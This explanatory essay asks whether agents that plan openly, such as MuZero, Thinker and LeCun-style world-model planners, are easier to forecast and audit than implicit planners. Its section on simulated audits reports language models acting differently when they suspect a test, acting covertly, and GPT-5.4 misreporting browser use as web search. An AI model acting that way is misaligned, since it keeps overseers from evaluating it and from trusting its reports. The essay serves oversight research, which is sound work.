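# Does explicit planning make learned agents easier to forecast and audit?

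## How agents plan, and what it means to forecast or audit them

A learned agent is a program that acts in some environment, such as a game or a street, and that learned how to choose its actions through training. Because nobody wrote the rules it follows, its overseers, the people responsible for it, can't look up what it will do next. They still need to know this, and whether it is acceptable. Some agents seem to make this easy because they plan before acting and leave a record that a person can read. Others plan inside a neural network's activations, the numbers its units pass to one another, and others react without planning. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) made what they believe is the first formal comparison of how predictable these agents are. They used a puzzle game, which is also useful for introducing the terms.

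### Sokoban and the basic terms

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. On each move the player steps up, down, left or right, or stays put. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable even though the game may continue for another hundred moves.

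The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and player. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action. In this version, every move subtracts 0.01, pushing a box onto a target adds 1, pushing it off again subtracts 1, and placing all four boxes adds 10. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. It produces a *policy*, which Zhu (2026) defines in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* as a mapping from the history of interaction to a probability for each action. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, so the policy can use the current state instead of the history.

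A *world model* is a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. In a board game, for example, it takes a board and a move and predicts the resulting board. Zhu notes that people use the term much more loosely, for video generators and even for policies that contain some knowledge of the world. The narrow sense matters for oversight because someone can run such a model forward and inspect its predictions. A *rollout* is one imagined sequence of states and actions.

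### Agents that plan with a world model

An explicit planner chooses actions by running a simulator or a learned world model forward and comparing the results, so its candidate plans exist as records. The best-known example is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained to superhuman strength in all three board games without giving it the rules. MuZero first turns the current observation into a list of numbers, the hidden state, which becomes the root of a search tree. It then picks a move like this:

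1. **Selection.** From the root, the search walks down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest score.
2. **Expansion.** When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the world model predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The network adds an estimate of the position's value and a probability for each possible next move.
3. **Backup.** The search carries the estimate back up the path and updates the average value and visit count of every action on it. If an action had an average of 0.5 after three visits and the new path is worth 0.9, its average rises to 0.6.
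4. **Choice.** After repeating this many times (800 in the board games, 50 in Atari), the agent draws its real move with probabilities proportional to the visit counts at the root.

The score in the selection step is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c \, P_a \, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

where $Q_a$ is the average value of action *a* so far, $P_a$ is the network's prior probability for it, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, *n* is the total number of tries for all the actions available at that point, and *c* starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. The formula favours actions that have turned out well, plus promising actions that the search has hardly tried.

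The moves in a MuZero rollout are readable, but the imagined positions may not be. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the hidden states only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities, so the states don't have to match real boards. Chung and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their MuZero a world model that predicts the board itself. Their version is therefore easier to inspect than the original, which matters when interpreting their results. MuZero also searches afresh before every move, so it isn't committed to the line it favoured a move earlier. On Atari games, the original played well even with a single simulation, when the network's first guess alone selects the move, so the recorded search may account for less of the behaviour than its prominence suggests.

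MuZero's search procedure is handcrafted. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) instead let the agent learn how to use its world model. Before each real move, a Thinker agent typically takes 19 imagined steps. At each step it chooses an action to try in the model and whether to jump back to the real current position, with a forced return after five steps in a row. The agent also receives running statistics on its rollouts, such as their average and best predicted return. Only real moves earn reward, so the agent learns to imagine in ways that improve its later real moves. In one Sokoban example it tried four rollouts, each pushing boxes towards targets in a different way, and then followed the third for its next five real moves. The agents also learned to abandon a rollout once it had reached a position they could not recover from. A person can watch the rollouts and the jumps back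 before the agent makes its real move.

### Planning inside a network

An implicit planner forms and evaluates future actions in its activations, with no separate world model or search procedure. The standard example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, and that memory has the same grid layout as the board. The usual version has three layers and runs them three times per move, for nine rounds of processing before the agent acts.

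Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent plans by its behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think, and the DRC did all three. It solved considerably more Sokoban levels when they gave it extra thinking time before it committed to a strategy. Because a set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, Bush and colleagues set a stricter test based on the agent's internal workings. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They concluded that the DRC meets these conditions.

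The researchers' main tool was the *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from a network's activations. One probe takes the 32 numbers that a layer of the DRC's memory holds for a single square and predicts whether the agent will push a box off that square, and in which direction. The researchers kept the probe simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself. They also trained equivalent probes on the raw board. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has probably already computed the information.

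Researchers call the DRC *model-free*, which means that its training used no learned model of the environment. The finished network could still contain one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the DRC's weights encode how each move changes a position, which is effectively part of a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the same idea with theory. It offers a proof that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy.

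### Agents that react

A non-planning agent maps what it observes to an action and shows no sign of weighing future actions. Chung and colleagues used an IMPALA agent as their non-planning agent. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method used to train it. Many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel, and a central learner adjusts the policy and an estimate of future reward, which it uses to judge the policy's choices. The trained agent takes in an image and returns action probabilities, without a world model or search. Chung and colleagues also removed the original network's memory component, which makes it even harder for the agent to carry a plan from one move to the next.

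The training method can't be what makes this agent a non-planner, because Bush's DRC and the Thinker agents were also trained with IMPALA. The agents differ in their networks and in whether they have a world model to query. The network may matter less than it seems, because Bush and colleagues also used IMPALA to train a 24-block network without any recurrence and found preliminary signs of planning in Sokoban, with the plan forming from layer to layer. That network wasn't the one used by the IMPALA agent in the forecasting study, so the finding doesn't refute the "non-planning" label there, but the label is best read as meaning that nobody has found planning in the agent yet.

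Language-model agents often plan in words. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model describes the state and reward it predicts for each candidate action. In a reasoning trace from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), an agent predicts that a mail server will still reject a message and switches to another fix before running anything. A driving vision-language-action model takes camera images, writes a short reason and outputs a path for the car, which is its plan. In both kinds of agent, activations may hold considerations that the text or the path leaves out.

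### Two kinds of forecast

A forecast is a probability, given before the fact, for what an agent will do or bring about. Chung and colleagues define two forms. An action forecast covers the next *L* actions:

$$\Pr\left(a_1, \dots, a_L \;\middle|\; s_0, a_0\right)$$

Here $s_0$ is the current state, $a_0$ is the action the agent has just chosen, and $a_1$ to $a_L$ are the actions that follow. For a self-driving car, the question might be whether it will turn left in the next minute. An event forecast gives the probability that some named event happens at least once within *L* steps:

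$$\Pr\left(g(s_k, a_k) = 1 \text{ for at least one } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L \;\middle|\; s_0, a_0\right)$$

The function *g* returns 1 if the event occurs, for instance if the car runs a red light, and 0 otherwise. In the Sokoban experiments, *L* was 5 and the event was the agent standing on a randomly chosen blue square that had no effect on the game.

An action forecast is hard because the whole sequence has to be right. With five possible moves per step, there are 3,125 five-step sequences, and a forecaster who is right 90% of the time at each step, independently, gets the full sequence right only 59% of the time. An event forecast doesn't require most of that detail, since many different routes lead through the same red light, but it does require knowledge of the surroundings as well as the agent. Someone who knows exactly how hard the car will accelerate still can't predict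 whether it will run the light without knowing when the light changes.

Having the policy doesn't settle either question, because future actions depend on future states, which nobody knows yet. A forecaster can use the agent's *inner state*, which is everything it computes on the way to an action, including plans and activations. In Sokoban, the plans of MuZero and Thinker were much more informative than the activations of the DRC or IMPALA. A forecaster can also run a copy of the agent in a separate world model and watch what it does. A pedestrian at the crossing can do neither, and must forecast from the car's motion alone.

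### Checking a plan and explaining an action

An *audit* compares an agent's plan or record with what is permitted, before or after the agent acts. Forecasting an action, checking a plan before the agent carries it out, and explaining an action afterwards are different tasks. People often confuse them, perhaps because a readable plan looks as if it should work for all three. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction. A forecaster might estimate a 5% chance that it will run the light. A checker compares its planned path with the traffic rules. If the car runs the light, an investigator tries to find out why.

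A plan can pass the check and still be a poor forecast. The car may replan, as MuZero does at every move, or the world may not respond as the plan assumes. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which several players submit their orders at once. An agent made plans using a language model as its simulator, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine. Those plans succeeded far less often than plans the agent had made in the engine itself. Reading them carefully wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the error was in how the simulator modeled the other players. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a related failure, in which an agent relies on its own optimistic simulation and takes an action whose preconditions don't hold. It recommends checking with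 the environment or a stronger model that the action is possible before the agent takes it.

Some plans are detailed enough to check but too vague to forecast from. Bush and colleagues decoded a plan from the DRC as a map of arrows showing where the agent will walk and push boxes. An overseer could use it to check whether a route crosses a forbidden square. But the map doesn't give the order of the moves, and the researchers' linear probes for predicting the action a given number of steps ahead did only modestly better than probes on the raw board.

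Forecasting can also succeed when the overseer has nothing to check. For example, a predictor trained on thousands of past trips might identify a likely red-light violation from speed and spacing alone. The overseer must then decide whether to stop the car based on a number, with no particular step to object to. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm may lead someone to shut down an agent that was about to behave well. Shielding, an older safety method, blocks actions that break a stated constraint and doesn't require a forecast of what the agent would have done next.

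Explanation has the weakest link to the other two tasks. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two accounts of an agent that match its past behaviour exactly but imply opposite decisions once someone changes the environment. The car, for example, may have run the light because it had learned to follow the vehicle ahead or because it had learned to save time. If every past violation happened behind another car, both explanations fit the record, but they imply different behaviour on an empty road. The same paper distinguishes *strong predictability*, where an observer can rule out every decision but one, from *weak predictability*, where an observer can rule out at least one. Weak predictability is of little use to a passenger who wants to know which way the car will turn, but it may be enough for a safety inspector if the decision it rules out is running the light.

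## The case for building agents that plan openly

The first argument for open planning is that an overseer can catch a mistake before the agent makes it. When a self-driving car plans its route through a junction before moving, a person or program can check the plan and stop the car if it would run a red light. AI safety researchers, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and several driving companies defend some version of this idea, though they don't all want the same kind of agent.

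### What a plan offers an overseer

Chung and colleagues present early warning as a last resort, on top of safer training and rules that block bad actions. How much a warning helps depends on how far ahead the plan reaches. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs roughly 14 metres to stop under hard braking. A plan that reaches one second ahead therefore leaves just enough room to stop if an automatic check brakes instantly. A person who takes a second and a half to react would need a plan that reaches about two and a half seconds ahead.

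The plan also has to contain something to check. Most rules concern outcomes. "Don't enter the junction on red" is about where the car will be and what colour the light will show, and a steering angle alone doesn't specify either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that without a world model, a checker can only verify how an agent's outputs relate to its inputs, when people usually care about the effects of those outputs. A rollout contains a predicted position for each step, so the checker can apply the rule as a yes-or-no test on each position. A reactive agent at the same junction supplies only its next command, so the checker has to make the predictions itself.

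Designers can also choose what a world model keeps track of. Reinforcement learning only trains a model-free agent to represent what affects its reward. If a delivery robot's reward counts only parcels per hour, the robot may never learn to tell a flower bed from a lawn, and then its activations won't show that it's about to drive over the flowers. Chung and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem in Sokoban by penalising the world model for any difference between the predicted board and the real one. Their model could then keep track of even the blue square, and the agents played no worse. A much smaller version of the model failed to track the square, so the model also needs enough capacity.

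This benefit isn't exclusive to planners, however. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, an essay for the driving-technology company Mobileye, describe a network that outputs both the car's controls and a "sensing state", a description of the road users and road layout around the car. Training on the sensing state pushes the network to detect a farm vehicle on the shoulder even when it doesn't affect the car's driving. They recommend this mainly because it reduces the data the network needs, but an overseer could also inspect the description. A world model adds predictions of where the farm vehicle and the car will be after each action the agent considers.

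### Why an overseer can't always recover the expectation later

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that for a large family of agents it is impossible in general to work out afterwards what the agent had expected. These agents learn a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is the total future reward they expect after taking it, and they mostly take the action with the highest value. Many different futures can add up to the same Q-value, so the value alone doesn't show which future the agent expected.

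The proof uses a tiny environment in which an agent moves twice, going up or down each time. The first move earns nothing. The second earns a reward of 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't, so both first moves have a value of 2. One agent may expect to go up twice and another to go down twice, even though their learned values are identical. Training a predictor on earlier agents with similar values doesn't help, because the values don't show which path an agent expects to take.

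Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expectation while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value they keep a *belief map*, *H*, which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action. Each time the algorithm updates a value, it also updates the map:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a') - H(s,a)\right)$$

Here *s* and *a* are the current state and action, *s′* is the next state, and *a′* is the action with the highest value there. The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and γ discounts later visits. The update is the ordinary one for Q-values, with the reward replaced by $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, a map that records the visit with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If the values and the maps both start at zero, multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding up the results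 gives exactly the Q-value. In the tiny environment, the map for going up has a 1 for each of the two upward moves, which gives 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The map for going down gives the same total from different entries.

The maps showed information that the values did not. In a taxi game, the maps for an agent's best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of past experience stopped taking cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. Running the agent forward in the real game would have shown the early stopping but not the overestimate that caused it.

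The impossibility proof requires more than one best policy. The guarantee that maps match values holds for agents that store their values in a table, but Yau and colleagues had only experimental support for neural networks. They also excluded the internal computations that produce a network's values, so their proof doesn't rule out finding a plan in the activations, as Bush seems to have done with probes in the DRC.

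Yau and colleagues' work supports having agents record their expectations from the start, and open planning is only one way to do that. A belief map adds up expected visits without giving their order, and it can overlay several routes, so it's less specific than a plan. But it needs no world model, and it runs alongside ordinary training without changing what the agent learns. It might be an easier option than planning where the environment is simple enough.

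Their use of "intended" also needs care, because a belief map includes expected side effects whether or not the agent wants them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intended only if another action would have been just as good for the agent if it were also certain to cause that outcome. A robot surgeon may know that an operation could kill the patient but not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not become as good as operating if it also killed the patient. Including side effects is probably an advantage for overseers, because side effects are often what they need to stop.

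### LeCun's objective-driven agents

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, wants to build the check into how an agent chooses its actions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an early version of his proposal, which had six modules, including a configurator that sets up the others for the task at hand. His April 2026 lecture slides, *World Models*, contrast reactive agents with "objective-driven" ones, which plan with a world model.

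An objective-driven agent turns its observations into a representation of the current state and produces a rollout for a proposed sequence of actions. A task objective scores the result, while *guardrail objectives* score the predicted states for safety. The search then adjusts the actions to get a better score. Roughly, the agent solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

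where *f* is the world model, $s_T$ is the final predicted state, and the two *C* terms are the task and guardrail costs. Slides from an earlier lecture by LeCun (2024) state the aim as systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning adjusts a network's habits, which may not carry over to a new situation. A guardrail applies to every plan the agent considers, however unfamiliar the situation, provided that the world model's predictions are still good there.

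The slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints, and whether they make the agent safe depends on which they are. Suppose running a red light lowers the task cost by 5, because the car arrives sooner, and raises the guardrail cost by 3. If the agent adds the costs, it runs the light. A hard constraint would rule out that plan however much time it saved. The slides present results for robots that plan with world models, but no experiments on guardrails.

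The plans LeCun proposes would also be hard for people to read. He argues that world models should predict in an abstract representation space and ignore irrelevant or unpredictable details, rather than be simulators or video generators. The resulting plan is a sequence of actions and lists of numbers, much like the hidden states in the original MuZero. Someone could train a guardrail to score those numbers, but a person couldn't tell from them that a pedestrian was there. It could also be a mistake to discard unpredictable details such as which way a child will run.

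Yann LeCun's proposal for hierarchical planning may make agents easier to audit. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level covers getting to the airport and catching a flight, and lower levels cover going down to the street and finding a taxi. An overseer could easily check a plan written like that. In a trained system, though, the levels would be learned, and their subgoals might not match anything we have an ordinary name for.

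LeCun overstates the limits of agents based on language models. His slides describe them as having "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and in an interview quoted in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he denies that language models can really search for an answer. The Qwen-AgentWorld agent that predicted the mail server's rejection is a counterexample to the first claim. A better argument would be that nothing in such an agent guarantees a prediction before each action or tests that prediction against a guardrail.

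LeCun was still making the safety case in October 2026. At a meeting in Seoul, he attributed recent security incidents involving AI agents mainly to weak safeguards and said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026). AMI Labs markets this architecture as the answer. In his April slides, he gives the company's long-term aim as becoming "the main provider of intelligent systems".

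### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and colleagues set a higher standard by asking for a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that an AI system will obey a rule, or an upper limit on the probability that it will break the rule. Such a guarantee requires three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

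For a self-driving car, the proposed specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. The world model covers other road users, the weather and the rest of the car. During the drive, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a backup with a smaller set of core safety rules if they don't. Because nobody can predict people exactly, the world model can include a range of behaviours for each person, and the car must be safe under all of them. If a pedestrian might either wait or step out, the plan has to be safe in both cases. This requirement presumably makes the car more cautious.

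The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the probability of an error is one in a thousand per step, the proof guarantees about a 90% chance of staying safe for 100 steps, but only 37% for 1,000. The true chance may be much higher, since many errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't establish that. Proponents respond to critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

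Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. The learned models inside MuZero and Thinker seem to belong at level 1, so planning with a learned model falls far short of the standard by itself. In their proposal, the agent doesn't have to plan at all. It can be produced by any method and doesn't have to be interpretable, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. The argument supports open world models and independent checkers much more than it supports agents with open plans.

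The main attempt to put the idea into practice has since changed direction. Dalrymple launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to demonstrate guaranteed AI in safety-critical work and build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had stopped funding specialised AI systems for this workflow because general models were likely to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

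In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Under the new plan, AI agents write most of the proofs, software checks them, and people focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions. This division of labour seems sensible, since a proof is useless if it proves the wrong thing. But it means the programme's best near-term demonstrations will probably involve software, where the rules of the environment are much easier to write down than on a street.

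### Driving companies that want inspectable steps

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, already runs something close to the check these proposals describe. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model produces explicit objects and road elements alongside its learned representations, which allows safety checks while the car is driving. Under the heading "You can't build trust with a black box", Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This system acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

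Waymo's system, in which a checker reviews the driver's planned paths, is good evidence that a company can check plans in real time on public roads. It doesn't show that the agent has to be an explicit planner, because Waymo describes the driver as a generative model that outputs paths and doesn't mention a search through rollouts. The checker is also partly learned, so some of the same questions apply to it as to the driver. In 2025 Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system and doesn't isolate the checker's effect.

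Waymo has reasons to emphasise this part of its design. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the first post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. In an interview accompanying the second post, a Waymo executive said that pure end-to-end systems, which go straight from sensor data to steering commands, couldn't meet the company's safety bar. Neither that post nor the interview includes the data behind the comparison. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its head start.

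Mobileye makes a similar case in *Compound AI* (2025), which recommends separate components for sensing, planning and acting, plus fixed safety rules that the car doesn't have to learn. The company credits this structure with keeping its systems "stable and interpretable", but the post also advertises the chip that runs them. Agarwal (2026) of General Motors argues in *Compound AI* that guardrails make an end-to-end model safer, but engineers still can't easily see why it proposed a bad path. For that, he says, they need readable intermediate outputs, such as the tracks of nearby vehicles and a map. Like Mobileye, he is recommending the architecture that his company is building.

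The most credible support may come from Tesla, which abandoned the approach. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying the company's old modular system was "so much easier to debug". Elluswamy had no commercial reason to praise the old design, so his concession carries more weight than Waymo's or Mobileye's endorsement. Tesla still switched to an end-to-end system because it found human values hard to write down as code. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also accept that a fixed description of the scene can leave out something important, although they cite Waymo's cars as proof that the loss can be small enough for safe driving.

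### What has to be true

All of this favours agents that plan openly only if they follow their plans, or depart from them rarely enough that the plans still give useful warning. An agent can break this condition by replanning, and a language-model agent can also break it by writing one plan and carrying out another.

The plan also has to be readable to whoever checks it. A passenger or a traffic-law checker can read a path on a road map, but an overseer can read a sequence of abstract representations only with a tool trained to interpret it, and then has to trust the tool.

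People and tools must then use the plan well. A passenger may look too late, or trust a path too much because it looks sensible. Software can check every path in time, but it will miss any danger that its rules don't cover or that it predicts incorrectly.

Finally, the drawbacks of planning openly have to be acceptable. Searching takes computing time, training a good world model takes data, and an agent that has to describe the world in its designers' terms may lose some of its skill. A car that drives worse because it has to plan openly could cause more crashes than its checker prevents.

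## Two cases against preferring planners

Requiring agents to plan openly is worthwhile only if overseers can't get the same warning from agents of other designs. One objection is that they can, by running a copy of the agent in a simulator or by reading its activations. If so, developers can build whatever works best. The other objection is that planning can make an agent harder to oversee, so favouring planners could be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks. The objections don't depend on each other, and they conflict at one point.

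### Running a copy of the agent

An overseer who has a copy of a self-driving car's policy and a simulator of the road can forecast the car's behavior by running the two together. The policy chooses an action for the current situation, the simulator computes the next situation, and this repeats for as many steps as the forecast covers. If the policy or the traffic involves chance, the overseer repeats the simulation many times and counts how often an event occurs. If the car runs the red light in 30 of 1,000 simulations, the forecast probability is 3%.

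Forecasting by simulation needs only the policy and a good enough model of the environment. It works whether the policy searches, plans in its activations or just reacts, because the simulator receives only the policy's actions. Chung and colleagues note that with a perfect model, an overseer could compute the exact probabilities of future actions and events. They trained separate world models for the DRC and IMPALA agents, which the agents never used to choose moves. The forecasts were very good as long as the models were accurate.

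A simulated run is also useful in many of the same ways as an explicit plan. It contains a predicted position for each step, so a checker can apply a traffic rule to it as well as to a planner's rollout. But it doesn't show the agent's own predictions.

Overseers can use this method on agents that already exist. Giacobbe (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used only the game emulator to explore every run that trained Atari agents could produce and test each run against safety properties. The best available agents reliably satisfied very few of these properties. Adding a shield that looked a limited number of steps ahead and blocked unsafe actions made all the agents safer on several properties, without any need to redesign them.

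Regulators have taken a similar approach to driverless cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials, and require their virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) calls the rules "strictly technology-neutral". CLEPA represents car-parts suppliers and helped to shape the rules, so it has an interest in keeping every design legal. Still, the rules seem to set requirements for how the car drives rather than how it decides. They also require each car to record safety-relevant data, which gives investigators a history of what it did.

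### What the simulator has to get right

The simulator has to produce whatever the agent senses, which for most agents is raw observations. Chung and colleagues therefore warn that the method may not suit a car that drives from camera images, which are hard to predict. An agent can avoid this problem by acting on a world model's compressed representation instead of the images. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method, latent shielding, that simulates an agent's next 15 steps in such a representation and checks them for unsafe states. But developers have to build the agent to work this way, so the overseer still constrains its architecture.

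Errors also build up over long rollouts. The 2023 method therefore keeps its rollouts short and uses a separate network to estimate the danger after they end. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) cautions that a latent shield's safety in the real environment depends on how faithfully the model captures that environment. The same dependence weakens the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

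Explicit planners are harder to simulate than other agents. A reactive agent needs one pass through its network for each simulated move, whereas Chung's MuZero runs 100 simulations per move and would need 500 to forecast five moves. The planner also looks ahead from every simulated position, so forecasting five moves of an agent that plans five moves ahead requires a world model that can run for ten. Simulating the agent works for any design in principle, but it takes the least computation for agents that have no plan to read.

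### Whether the agent behaves normally in a simulation

The simulated world also has to look real enough for the agent to act as it normally would. For a Sokoban network, this presumably just means using boards similar to those it trained on, since it may act differently on unfamiliar ones. A language-model agent might detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which one language model invents a scenario and another acts in it. The audited model then compared a transcript of the audit with one from real use and picked the more realistic one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 1% of the time, while a model that couldn't tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time. Having the audited model criticise each simulated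 step, and revising the step in response, raised these figures to 26% and 6%.

In the more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm hidden in routine work more often, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The harmful requests had also become subtler, so the change doesn't prove that suspecting a test had affected either model's earlier behaviour.

Other evidence on that point is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and in one episode a model concluded that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing such suspicions changed how often models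 acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on their answers. The problem may be worst for high-stakes tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that models aren't yet deployed on many of the high-stakes tasks that worry evaluators, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

OpenAI has found a way to avoid most of these cues. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off before a reply, and had a newer model write the reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved. When they asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. On this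 and two other measures of suspicion, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

For misbehaviours whose rate changed substantially, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But in one case it greatly underestimated how often a misbehaviour would occur. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 conversations per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can reduce.

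Simulations forecast rates across many conversations, which can help a company decide whether to release a model but not which conversation to stop. They also miss rare events. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

Reading activations avoids the question of realism, because the overseer examines the real agent in the real situation. A probe is also quick to run, which matters when a car needs to brake within a second. Bush and colleagues' arrows show that people can recover a plan from at least one network that has no search procedure. But the overseer must know what to look for and have labelled examples to train the probe. The network must also represent the relevant fact. The delivery robot never learned about flower beds, so a probe would find nothing, but a simulation with a good map would still show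 the robot driving over them.

### Strong planners choose moves that people can't guess

The remaining arguments against planners concern planning itself. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI safety. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names the idea after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he couldn't write convincingly about a character far more intelligent than himself.

A novice can't predict every move a chess master would make, because anyone who could do that could play as well as the master by making the same moves. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they made it better at chess than they were.

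The novice can still predict the result. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

A chess novice rated 1200 should score about 0.1% of the points against a master rated 2400. If the novice has a 25% chance of guessing each of the master's moves, the chance of guessing five in a row is also about 0.1%. The novice's action forecast, of the master's next five moves, will therefore almost always be wrong, even though the event forecast, that the master will win, will almost always be right.

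Arbital sharpens the contrast with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In the chess example, RandomBlue would draw each move at random from the probabilities that the novice assigns to the master's moves. The novice is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about the master's, but has a much better chance of beating RandomBlue. A surprising move from the master probably means that the novice has missed something and will lose sooner, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one. Knowing that an agent is skilled and wants to win therefore gives an observer information that the move probabilities don't include.

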